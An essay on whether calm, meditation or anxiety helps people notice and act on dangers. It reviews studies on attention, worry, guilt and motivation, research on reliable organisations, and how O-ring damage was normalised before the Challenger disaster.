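A director can build a safety margin only around dangers that somebody has noticed. People can be vigilant in two ways. One inspector watches the gauges closely and sees small changes that others miss, while another sees no more than average but treats any odd reading as a possible fault. Psychologists distinguish the two by counting a person's false alarms as well as the real faults they find.

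Suppose a plant produces 10,000 readings, 100 of which come from real faults. These illustrative figures follow the standard mathematical model of detection:

| Inspector | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 495 |
| More easily alarmed | 85 | about 1,270 |
| More attentive | 85 | 495 |

The easily alarmed inspector sees no better than the ordinary one but reports faults on weaker evidence. For each extra fault they find, they raise about 52 extra false alarms. By the smoke-detector reasoning, this trade-off is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than about fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. The attentive inspector finds the same faults without the extra false alarms.

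Calm could plausibly make people less easily alarmed, and meditation could plausibly make them more attentive. Both might happen to the same person.

### Three months on retreat

The best evidence that meditation improves attention comes from people who meditated a great deal. In *Intensive meditation training improves perceptual discrimination and sustained attention* (2010), Katherine MacLean and her colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to a waiting list or to a three-month retreat, where participants spent about five hours a day practising keeping their attention on one thing, such as their breath.

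The test was deliberately dull. For about half an hour, participants watched vertical lines flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds each. Nine in ten were long, and participants had to press a key when they saw a short one. Beforehand, the researchers adjusted the short line's length until each person could spot it about 75% of the time.

After the retreat, the meditators could distinguish lines that were closer in length, while people on the waiting list hadn't improved. The meditators were no better at staying accurate as the test went on, but the researchers had made the test harder to match their improvement. When the people on the waiting list went on their own retreat, the researchers kept the lines the same before and after. This time they both saw the difference better and stayed accurate for longer. MacLean suggests that this is because an easier task takes less effort to keep doing.

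The score accounted for false alarms, so the meditators had become more attentive and weren't just pressing the key more often.

*Learning to Pay Attention* (Jones, 2007) also describes a study in which intensive meditation training reduced the "attentional blink", where people who have just spotted one target often miss another that appears within about half a second. *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* reports that people who had meditated for three months were better at holding back a habitual response. That could help an operator who has repeatedly dismissed a harmless alarm avoid dismissing a real one out of habit.

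These results are encouraging, but few people who run hazardous technology will spend three months on retreat. The waiting list is also a weak comparison, because the people on it weren't doing anything demanding that might have sharpened their attention too. Participants also knew which group they were in before their first test, which could have affected how hard they tried.

### Courses of a few weeks

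MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, gave a slightly shorter version of the test to 63 people who had never meditated. They randomly assigned participants to an eight-week mindfulness course or to an equally long course of exercise, music and advice on nutrition. Participants took their first test before they knew their assignment.

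Both groups had similar amounts of class time and homework, and the mindfulness group's attention improved no more than the other group's. MacCoon and colleagues were unsure whether the mindfulness course helps people stay accurate over time.

One possible reason is that participants practiced less, with roughly 60 hours of classes and homework compared with about 450 hours on the retreat. The other is that the comparison was fairer. If the people on MacLean's waiting list had spent three months on some other absorbing activity, the meditators' advantage might have shrunk.

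Pooling many trials gives a more favourable picture. *Mindfulness Training in Military Settings*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 111 randomised trials with 9,538 participants, which excluded single-session exercises. Mindfulness courses improved several mental abilities, including sustained attention and the accuracy of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The gains ranged from 0.26 to 0.64 of a standard deviation compared with people who did nothing or were on a waiting list, and from 0.19 to 0.39 compared with people who did some other activity. A gain of 0.19 would put the average trained person ahead of about 58% of the comparison group, and a gain of 0.39 ahead of about 65%.

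The military review also mentions a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged the overall effects of mindfulness training to be small but found moderately strong evidence, from 23 studies, that it helps attention. It lists improvements in driving, marksmanship and workplace safety behaviour, which are closer to the jobs in question than watching lines on a screen.

Many of the trials are small and short, though. *The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* reviewed 56 of them, and the typical one had 43 participants. In 44 of the 56, researchers didn't test participants again after the course ended, so those trials can't show whether people are still more attentive months later.

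The effects of a few minutes' practice are harder to interpret. In *Examining the Impact of Brief Mindfulness Practice on Sustained Attention*, Hughes, Ball and colleagues (2025) had 117 people do either one short mindfulness exercise or another activity. Participants then took a test in which they had to respond to nearly everything on the screen but hold back when a rare item appeared. The mindfulness group reacted faster, but speed can also hurt performance on this test, because someone who responds quickly to everything has less time to stop.

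Signals appear much more often in all these tests than they do when someone is watching for a catastrophe. In MacCoon's version, a short line appeared about every 20 seconds on average. An operator may wait years for a warning sign, which may be a drift too slow to notice at a glance.

The studies also don't show that calm itself helps people notice more. Meditators on retreat practised concentrating for hundreds of hours, which could have sharpened their attention even if they had stayed as anxious as before. Someone who is just naturally calm hasn't had that practice, so the studies give no reason to expect them to notice more than anyone else.

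### Reacting to one's own mistakes

A person watching for danger also needs to catch their own errors. When people press the wrong key in an experiment, an electrical signal near the front of the scalp peaks within about a tenth of a second. A later signal, 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake, seems to reflect consciously realising it. We might expect both signals to be weaker in meditators if practised calm made people indifferent to mistakes, and stronger if meditation made them more attentive.

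Researchers who pooled 15 studies found little evidence that meditation makes people notice more or less. Among healthy people, the early signal was about 0.16 of a standard deviation stronger in meditators, but a further analysis showed that the data were almost as likely if meditation had no effect as if it had one. For the later signal, the data were about six times as likely if there was no effect. People with years of practice didn't show a larger change in the early signal than people with minutes of it, which also counts against a real effect. Every study had a high risk of bias by one standard checklist.

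A clear increase would have been hard to interpret anyway. Meditators might have a stronger early signal because they pay closer attention, but anxious people also tend to have one, possibly because mistakes upset them more.

There is no good evidence that meditators' brains stop registering mistakes, which gives some support to defenders of calm. But pressing the wrong key is a very small mistake that people usually notice at once, while an engineer who approved the wrong valve may not find out for years.

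### Learning from good and bad surprises

Noticing events matters, but so does what people learn from them. The short meditation sped up learning from better-than-expected results. That could be a problem for someone watching for a rare disaster, because most of what they see is mildly good news.

Suppose an engineer keeps an estimate of how often a safety test fails. After each test, she moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0% if the test passed, or towards 100% if it failed. If her estimate is 10%, a pass lowers it to 9% and a failure raises it to 19%. If one test in ten fails, her estimate will go up and down but average 10%.

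Now suppose she learns twice as fast from good news, so that she moves two-tenths of the way after a pass but still one-tenth after a failure. Her estimate, d, will settle around the point where the two pulls balance:

0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − d) = 0.9 × 0.2 × d

The left side is the average rise from failures and the right side is the average fall from passes. Solving for d gives about 5.3%, so she now thinks failures are about half as common as they are, even though she has seen every one.

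The effect is worse when the bad event has never happened. If she first estimates the yearly chance of a meltdown at 1% and learns this way, thirty quiet years will lower her estimate to about 0.04% at the slower rate and about 0.001% at the faster one. Both are far too low, because thirty quiet years are only weak evidence that a plant is safe.

However, Golubickis and colleagues didn't find that meditators neglect bad news. Their participants, who had little or no experience of meditation, spent five minutes on either a breathing exercise or a puzzle. They then saw pairs of Japanese characters and tried to learn from unreliable feedback which character in each pair was more often correct. The better character was correct 80% of the time in the easiest pair and 60% in the hardest.

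The researchers fitted a model that estimated separately how fast people learned from good and bad surprises. It gave a probability of about 94% that the meditators learned faster from good surprises, and about 62% that they learned faster from bad ones. The second figure leans towards faster learning but doesn't show a clear effect. The results also don't establish that meditation speeds up learning from good surprises more than from bad ones, because the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed.

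The meditators also wanted more evidence before they responded, and they were more willing to keep trying the option that looked worse, which is how people discover that a first impression was wrong. Both tendencies would be useful in someone watching for danger. But the meditators were no more accurate, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the people who did the puzzle. The analysis included only 55 people, so all these findings need to be replicated.

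Long practice may have a different effect. Golubickis and colleagues mention brain-scanning research in which experienced meditators, and people who had finished an eight-week course, responded less strongly than others when a reward differed from what they expected. If they also learn less from such surprises, experienced meditators might be slower to become complacent during a long run of quiet years, but also slower to respond to a bad surprise, which would be a much worse trait in a plant director.

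### Giving up on a bad project

A director may notice a warning and still discount it because she has already spent so much on the project. Money that can't be recovered is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't affect whether to continue. People often take it into account anyway, for example by finishing a building they no longer need just because the plans were expensive.

Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade reported four studies of the sunk-cost bias in *Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation* (2014). In one, people who were more mindful in general were better at ignoring sunk costs. The other three were experiments in which participants listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them to focus on the present moment or told them to let their minds wander, and then made decisions about past investments. In one experiment, 78% of the meditators resisted the bias, compared with 44% of the others.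 The researchers concluded that meditation made people think less about the past and future, which made them feel less bad and so helped them ignore sunk costs.

This benefit may not be real. If it is, it is large for fifteen minutes of practice, and it applies to the kind of decision a laboratory faces when an expensive system starts to look dangerous.

Vahl, Rittich and colleagues (2014), a group of students at the University of Göttingen, noticed a weakness in the design. Mind-wandering tends to make people unhappier, so it might have made the bias worse while the meditation did nothing. In *Hilft uns Meditation bessere wirtschaftliche Entscheidungen zu treffen?*, they therefore added a group who heard no recording, and a version of each story in which nobody had spent any money yet. Meditation had no significant effect in either of their two experiments, with 192 and 146 people, whichever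 group they compared it with.

The meditation seems to have worked, because those who did it focused more on their breathing and the present moment. The bias also appeared, since people decided more sensibly when there was no past spending to consider. If Vahl and colleagues divided people evenly, each group had about 24 to 32 members. That would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 78% and 44%, but not one a third of that size.

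Later research on people's general level of mindfulness found that more mindful people were fairly consistently more willing to abandon an unprofitable project. The link between mindfulness and ignoring past spending was less consistent, so mindful people may just be more willing to stop things. That could be useful in a laboratory with a dangerous system, whatever the reason, but this research compares different people and can't show that meditating would make a stubborn director more willing to stop.

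The psychologist Ellen Langer uses "mindfulness" in a different sense, to mean the habit of actively noticing new things, which seems useful for someone watching for danger. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, tried to repeat an earlier success with short online exercises in this habit. In two larger studies, the exercises neither made people more mindful in Langer's sense nor reduced their biases.

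### What anxious people notice

Anxiety can improve attention as well. In *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013) used the same kind of test as Hughes, where people respond to almost every item but hold back when a rare one appears. Participants made fewer mistaken responses during the parts of the test when they knew they might get an electric shock at any moment. So the threat immediately helped them with one of the skills that three months of meditation had improved.

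Threats tend to draw the attention of people who are anxious by temperament. *Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (Bar-Haim et al., 2007) combined 172 studies, most of which used threatening words or faces, and found a moderate bias of about 0.45 standard deviations in anxious people.

But people who are drawn to threats don't necessarily see them accurately. Becker and Rinck (2004), in *Sensitivity and response bias in fear of spiders*, flashed pictures of spiders and other small animals too briefly for people to see them well. People who feared spiders were no better than others at telling whether a picture showed a spider, but they needed less evidence to say it did.

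The psychologist Tsachi Ein-Dor argues that anxious people benefit everyone around them because they detect danger early. He studies attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry that the people one depends on will reject or abandon one. In *Effective Reaction to Danger* (2011), Ein-Dor, Mikulincer and Shaver put each of 46 small groups of students in a room that gradually filled with smoke, apparently from a faulty computer. Higher attachment anxiety was associated with noticing the smoke sooner. People high in attachment avoidance, who prefer not to rely on others, got out faster once somebody had noticed it. Ein-Dor takes this as evidence that groups do better with a mixture of temperaments.

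In *Scared saviors* (2012), Ein-Dor and Tal led students to believe they had accidentally set off a virus that was wiping the experimenter's computer, and asked them to alert the technicians. On the way, the students had four opportunities to delay, such as a request for help. The more anxious students were less willing to be held up. Here anxiety affected how people passed on a warning about a danger they already knew about.

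The smoke experiment is unusually realistic, but every group in it faced smoke. It didn't test how often the same anxious students would raise the alarm over a harmless smell, such as burnt toast, so it can't show whether they were attentive or easily alarmed. Attachment anxiety is also mainly about relationships, so an engineer who worries that her colleagues will reject her might spot smoke quickly but hesitate to tell a popular project leader that his design is unsafe.

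Smoke is also a danger that people have evolved and learned to recognise, and it gets steadily more obvious. The early signs of a catastrophe with a new technology may be a few strange lines in a long log. Finding them requires patience and memory as much as a quick reaction, and anxiety seems to make memory worse. *Anxiety and working memory capacity* (Moran, 2016) combined 177 samples and found that more anxious people scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on tests of working memory. Most of this evidence is correlational, but threatening people with shocks has a similar effect on some tasks. *Describing the interplay between anxiety and cognition* (Vytal et al., 2012) found that the threat impaired performance on easier versions of a memory task but not on the hardest, perhaps because the hardest version left people no spare capacity for worrying.

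That pattern counts against the idea that fear will keep control room operators alert, since watching gauges on a quiet night is an easy task that leaves plenty of room for worry. A frightened operator might be the first to smell smoke but still lose track of which readings had changed in the past hour, so it would help to write them down.

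## Does feeling calmer make people do less about a danger?

An operator who records a series of odd readings still has to act on them. The engineer kept asking about her cracked valve for a month because she was worried, and a calmer engineer might have asked only once.

### Worry and protection

In one survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who worried more also tended to report becoming more careful. Song, Xu and colleagues asked 798 Chinese residents in December 2022, just after China lifted its strictest controls, whether they had changed their behavior, for example by avoiding restaurants or washing their hands more (*Perceived protective behavioral changes in Chinese residents post-dynamic zero-COVID policy lifting*, 2024). Worry had a correlation of 0.33 with increased care, and predicted it better than age, sex, coping style or how serious people thought an infection would be.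 Fear had a lower correlation (0.24), but the researchers asked eight questions about worry and only one about fear, so they probably measured fear less accurately.

The link was weaker among 547 students in Britain, Italy and Austria in April 2020. *Worry, Perceived Threat and Media Communication as Predictors of Self-Protective Behaviors* (Vacondio, Priolo and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.20 between worry and protective behaviour, so the two shared only about 4% of their variation.

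What people worry about also matters. Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*, asked 253 Polish students how willing they would be to take precautions over the next few months. Students who worried more about health were more willing (a correlation of 0.29), but those who worried more about restrictions, such as being unable to travel or see friends, were less willing (−0.19). A director may worry about missing a launch date as well as about an accident. If meditation mainly calms her worry about the date, it could make her more careful.

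Climate change researchers also distinguish useful feelings from harmful ones. Gezer, Yıldırım and İlhan (2025), in *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, separate worry, which consists of thoughts about the climate, from anxiety, which also disturbs people's sleep and concentration. They cite research linking worry to recycling and other green behaviour, and say that mild worry can be useful but severe worry is debilitating.

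Experiments on climate messages are less encouraging, and suggest that feeling bad may lead people to share a message but not to do something harder. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team reported testing eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The one designed to arouse negative emotions did the most to make people share information about climate change, but none of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting.

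### Beliefs that cause both worry and action

The pandemic correlations don't show that worry made people act. Suppose two people live near a reactor, and one reads a report and concludes that the reactor is unsafe. She worries more than her neighbour and also buys iodine tablets. If she took up meditation and worried less, she would still believe the report and might buy the tablets anyway.

Something like this probably happened in Vacondio's study, where some students were asked about the coronavirus and the others about seasonal flu. Those asked about the coronavirus reported more worry and more precautions, but it was also more dangerous, and governments were telling everyone to take precautions against it. This difference between the diseases presumably accounts for part of the overall correlation between worry and precautions.

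Vacondio and colleagues also ran an experiment within the study, in which some students read how many people had died of the disease and others read how many had recovered. Reading about deaths made students more worried but no more careful. This is weak evidence that worry doesn't lead to precautions, because the death figures raised worry by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation of 0.20 between worry and precautions were causal, precautions would have risen by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation (0.25 × 0.20), which is far too little to detect with 547 people.

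### Calming people after an election

A better test is to calm people who are upset about something and see whether they do less about it. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 people who voted for Hillary Clinton. In all six samples, people who used reappraisal more, for example by seeing the situation in less negative terms, took or planned less political action, such as protesting or donating money, though the average correlation was modest (−0.21).

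Two of the six studies were experiments, with 600 people in total. Participants watched a two-minute film about Donald Trump's first 100 days as president. The researchers told some of them to reappraise it, perhaps by thinking that in 20 years it would "be a blip", and told the rest to let themselves feel whatever they felt. Reappraisal reduced negative emotion by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments. It didn't reduce how much political action people planned. Those who reappraised planned slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance.

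Ford and colleagues still think calming people hinders action, because those who felt less negative emotion after the film planned to do less. They suggest the instruction to reappraise also made some people want to assert their independence or political identity, which cancelled out the effect. That is possible, but the experiments changed only whether people reappraised, so the link between emotion and action is still a correlation and is open to the same objection as the pandemic studies. The drop in action the researchers infer is also less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for these experiments to confirm or rule out.

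Later work by the same group further supports their view. University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress* describes an experiment in which people watched clips from programmes such as Tucker Carlson Tonight and The Rachel Maddow Show. Some responded naturally, while others distracted themselves or used reappraisal. The results, from 1,277 people, supported the group's earlier finding from daily diaries that people who managed their feelings about politics effectively felt better but were less motivated to act. Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026), in *Political Is Personal*, found a similar correlation among 1,188 people during the 2024 US election.

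These results may not apply to equanimity, because someone who calms down by deciding that a presidency will soon be forgotten also has less reason to protest. Sobkow's study tested this kind of thinking by having students describe good consequences of the pandemic, such as people helping each other more. Their willingness to take precautions fell by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. The study's other three exercises had no clear effect, so this result could be a fluke.

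Equanimity doesn't change people's beliefs, so it might interfere less with action. Ford discusses this possibility in the podcast interview *This Election*. The interview's description mentions newer research on accepting emotions and cultivating positive ones, approaches that may let people feel better and stay politically engaged.

Calming people can also change which actions they favour. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* reports that training in reappraisal reduced people's negative emotions about violence by the FARC, a guerrilla group, and increased their support for conciliatory statements. If calm has the same effect on a company that fears a rival, the company could become more willing to offer a joint pause, and so do more about the danger.

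### Meditation and motivation

Meditation might also reduce action by making people content with how things are. *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (Hafenbrack and Vohs, 2018) tested this in a series of experiments. Participants listened to an 8-to-15-minute recording that either guided them to focus on their breathing or told them to let their minds wander. The researchers then described a task, such as solving word puzzles or retyping a software company's legal terms, and asked participants how motivated they were to do it.

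Across six experiments with 745 people, those who meditated were less motivated than the comparison group by 0.28 of a standard deviation, which would put the average meditator below about 61% of that group. In one experiment, meditators were less motivated even when the researchers presented the task as pleasant.

But the meditators did the tasks just as well. In 14 experiments with 1,588 people, including some the researchers hadn't published before, the meditators performed 0.07 standard deviations better on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafenbrack and Vohs think two effects cancel out. Meditation makes people think less about the future, so they feel less energetic, but it also lets them put their problems aside and concentrate.

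The mind-wandering may have caused the difference, as it may have in Hafenbrack's sunk-cost experiments. It could have raised people's motivation by making them think about their plans. In a follow-up study, Oberleiter, Wainig and Tran (2022) found that a brief mindfulness exercise had no overall effect on whether people felt pressured into a task or saw no point in doing it.

The effect may also depend on whether the goal is the person's own. Carleton University's *Mindfully Motivated* describes preliminary evidence that ten minutes of meditation sustains or even increases people's motivation to pursue their own goals, but this benefit didn't appear for an arbitrary laboratory task.

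That difference fits the decoupling model, in which equanimity makes people's desires depend more on their values. An engineer who cares about safety might keep asking about a valve after she stops feeling alarmed, while a colleague who sees safety checks as a chore might lose the little interest he had. This is speculative because these experiments measured motivation within minutes of a single session, whereas the engineer has to stay motivated for a month.

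### Guilt and making amends

Guilt is another unpleasant feeling that makes people act. In *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2022), Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal reported eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?* describes the first. People wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day, then listened to a breathing meditation or a control recording. The meditation reduced their guilt.

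Meditation also made people less willing to make amends. In one experiment, participants divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday gift for someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated gave the wronged person about 17% less, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022).

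If this holds outside the laboratory, a director whose plant has leaked and made its neighbours ill might do less for them after meditating, and might feel less need to find out what went wrong. That would be a serious problem, because small accidents are among the few warnings of a large one. But the money in the experiment was imaginary, and a real director would also have lawyers, regulators and angry neighbours pushing her to act.

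Other kinds of meditation may avoid the problem. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating Away a Guilty Conscience* says that loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise feeling warmth towards others, relieves stress without weakening the wish to make amends. Even breathing exercises don't make people selfish in general. Hafenbrack and different colleagues reported in 2020 that mindfulness made people more helpful. Mindfulness could do this and still weaken the wish to make amends if it makes people kinder but reduces guilt, which is sometimes their main reason for helping.

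### Fear without a remedy

Fear doesn't always lead to action. The communication researcher Kim Witte explained why in her extended parallel process model. People who think a threat is serious try to reduce it if they believe they can. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or denying the danger.

If a town learns that its dam could fail, residents who know a safe route to higher ground will probably plan how to use it. Those who think there is no way out may stop reading the warnings, and more frightening warnings would only give them more reason to stop.

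The pandemic evidence fits the model only partly. The Polish students who felt that people could control the pandemic were more willing to take precautions (a correlation of 0.35). Sobkow and colleagues also asked some students to describe how they could protect themselves and their families, but the exercise didn't make them more willing to take precautions. The researchers didn't check whether it changed how capable the students felt, so it may not have.

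The prediction that fear backfires when people feel helpless has weaker support than the rest of the model. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred papers on frightening messages. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective, but messages without this didn't generally backfire.

If the model is even roughly right, calm could have opposite effects on different people. A frightened resident who has an escape plan might put off practising it once she calms down, while a neighbour who had been too frightened to read the warnings might read them and discover the safe route. The neighbour's case resembles the claim by former sufferers from AI dread that they could do useful work only after calming down. Nobody seems to have tested whether meditation affects these two kinds of people differently.

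### Fear of nuclear war

The psychologist Susan Fiske's 1987 review of research on Americans' attitudes to nuclear war in the 1980s provides a rough test of these ideas. Most people expected to die if there was a nuclear war, but they said they seldom worried about one and did nothing to prevent it. This could be the avoidance that Witte describes or the failure of imagination that Anders complained of, and it is hard to tell which from surveys.

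People who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to worry more than others and to picture a war more concretely. They were also more likely to believe that ordinary citizens could make a difference. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared these activists with survivalists, who prepared shelters and supplies. Activists tended to think that people could prevent a war but not survive one, while survivalists tended to think the opposite. So people who took the same danger seriously responded very differently, depending on what they thought would work.

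This favours the view that worry leads to useful action only when people see something useful to do. But the evidence is correlational, and activism may have produced some of the activists' worry and confidence, because people who join a campaign hear a lot about nuclear war and meet others who think they can stop it.

Public alarm also faded before the danger did. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York. The movement had lost much of its strength by the mid-1980s, but the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until about 1986. Anders wanted people to think of the bomb every morning, but few could do so for years.

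### People who are already paid to act

Most of this research is about members of the public, who have to give up their own time or money to act on a danger and who know that one more letter or protester will probably make no difference. Without a strong feeling, they may have little motivation to act, so calming them could plausibly reduce how much they do.

Calm probably does little harm when the work has already been assigned. An official who inspects reactors has a salary, a timetable and legal duties, so she will probably carry out a scheduled inspection whether or not she is worried. The participants in Hafenbrack and Vohs's experiments were in a similar position. The researchers paid them and gave them a task, and meditation didn't make them do it any worse.

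Fear may still affect which work officials take on. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. It is unclear whether the film contributed to the treaty, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and by 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader who was willing to negotiate.

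Nobody assigns officials some of the most important things they can do, such as an engineer asking about a valve for the fourth time, or a director delaying a launch that everyone else wants. In these cases officials are more like the public, because they have to start something unpopular on their own initiative. Ford's first experiments come closest to testing whether calm discourages such action. They found no clear drop in what people planned to do, but planning to protest is much easier than stopping a launch.

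A calm engineer can guard against losing interest in a danger by acting while she is still alarmed. Before the first meeting ends, she can get the manager to choose who will replace the valve and when, and she can set a calendar reminder to check on that date. She will then ask about the valve again even if she has felt calm since the meeting.

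## Can an organisation stay alert when its leaders are calm?

A calendar reminder lets an engineer follow up on a danger that no longer alarms her. An organisation can do the same with rules that stop a launch and staff who are paid to look for faults. If these work, the person in charge may not need to feel afraid.

### Chronic unease

Many safety specialists want managers in hazardous industries to be constantly wary, a state they call "chronic unease". The term was popular but vague. *Chronic unease for safety in managers* (Fruhen, Flin and McLeod, 2014) identified five components from descriptions in nine articles: pessimism, a propensity to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", roughly the ability to picture how things could go wrong.

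Of the five components of chronic unease, only pessimism and worry are matters of temperament. The other three are mental abilities, and a calm manager could have all of them. Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector for *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, and flexible thinking came up more often than any other component. The managers described chronic unease as good for safety, both good and bad for teamwork, and bad for business and for themselves.

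These two studies are weak evidence that unease prevents accidents. The first worked out what other writers meant by the term, and the second asked managers for their own impressions. Fruhen and colleagues say only that unease "may be a desirable state". Comparing accident rates wouldn't easily show whether unease helps, because a dangerous plant gives its manager more reason to be uneasy. Uneasy managers could therefore have more accidents than relaxed ones even if their unease prevented some.

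### Preoccupation with failure

The idea of a high-reliability organisation comes from a project that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the researchers had noticed some hazardous organisations doing far better than expected, and went to watch them work. They started with American air traffic control, a Californian power company and two navy aircraft carriers, and later added a nuclear plant.

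*Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe's short article for managers, recommends five practices based on such organisations. The first, "preoccupation with failure", means encouraging people to report errors and treating each small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere. Weick and Sutcliffe think this is necessary because success makes people overconfident and less willing to hear opposing views.

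Some descriptions treat preoccupation with failure as a feeling. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* says that reliable systems "worry chronically", and acknowledges that this is hard to sustain. The 2007 book *Managing the Unexpected* instead describes alertness as "embedded in practices". A night shift that logs every small fault and reviews the log each morning is preoccupied with failure in this sense, even if nobody on it is worried.

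The management researcher Vogus and his colleagues think feelings matter too. They propose that people work more reliably when they feel hope and doubt at the same time and want to help others, because this makes them more receptive to what others think. On this view, a team that felt only calm or only fear would be less reliable.

The main weakness of this research is that it began with successful organisations. Bourrier says the Berkeley group decided upfront which organisations counted as highly reliable, and never intended to test a large sample. Suppose that 80% of all hazardous organisations are preoccupied with failure, and that this habit makes no difference to their safety. Researchers who visited four safe ones would have a 41% chance of finding the habit in all four (0.8^4), and might conclude that it kept them safe. To test that conclusion, they would need to visit unsafe organisations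 as well. Studies of accidents have the opposite problem, since they seldom look at organisations that had the same habits but avoided accidents.

It is also unclear whether the lessons apply to new technology. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the organisations in the Berkeley project used stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. Safety was also their main purpose, or close to it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without losing much, whereas a company with a product to launch has to trade safety against other goals. Staff who know how a system looks when it is working properly can be preoccupied with departures from that state, but the developers of a new system may not know which surprises matter.

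### How damage became normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Each joint had two rubber rings, called O-rings, to hold in the hot gas, and the second ring was meant to back up the first.

NASA had known for years that the booster joint was faulty. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Managers at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, never recommended a redesign.

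The designers hadn't expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. The shuttle landed safely, and nobody mentioned the damage at the review before the next flight. When more rings came back damaged, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers treated this difference of about 5% as a safety margin and kept flying.

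In April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a different joint to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. That ring never sealed, but the backup held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a "launch constraint", meant to prevent further flights until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't happen again. He waived it for six launches in a row before the Challenger disaster.

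The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which people lowered their standards because they had got away with it last time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the managers had at first looked "amoral" and "calculating" to her, but that she learned from the original documents that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she denies that anyone was playing Russian roulette and says that engineering analysis and a series of safe returns had convinced both engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe to fly.

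Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept what they once saw as a fault. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't alarm anyone enough. Some were mixed, because a flight with less damage or none would follow one with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. For example, Thiokol attributed bad damage in January 1985 partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

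Feynman and Vaughan agree that safe returns persuaded people to accept the damage, but they disagree about whether those people knew they were gambling. If those people did know, more fear might have stopped them. If Vaughan is right, most of the managers sensed no danger, so advice to listen to their fears would have been useless.

The safe returns were weak evidence of safety, like thirty quiet years at a plant. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still have had about a 38% chance of all succeeding (0.96^24).

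### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. In a telephone conference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). The O-rings had been at that temperature on the coldest flight so far, and hot gas had blown past two of them.

One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had been frightened for some time. Six months earlier he had written to his managers about his "honest and very real fear" that they would lose a flight. When people on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he could only say that the cold was "away from goodness", according to his testimony to the Presidential Commission. His unease came from examining the rings himself, so it was probably informed by expertise, but it didn't persuade anyone who hadn't seen the same evidence.

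Better evidence was available. The managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The commission put them back in:

| Temperature of the rings | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect on which seven of the 24 flights were damaged, the chance that the four coldest were all among them would be only about one in 300. Anyone could have worked this out calmly. Boisjoly's fear led him to temperature, the right variable, but a frightened team that looked only at the damaged flights would have missed the pattern too.

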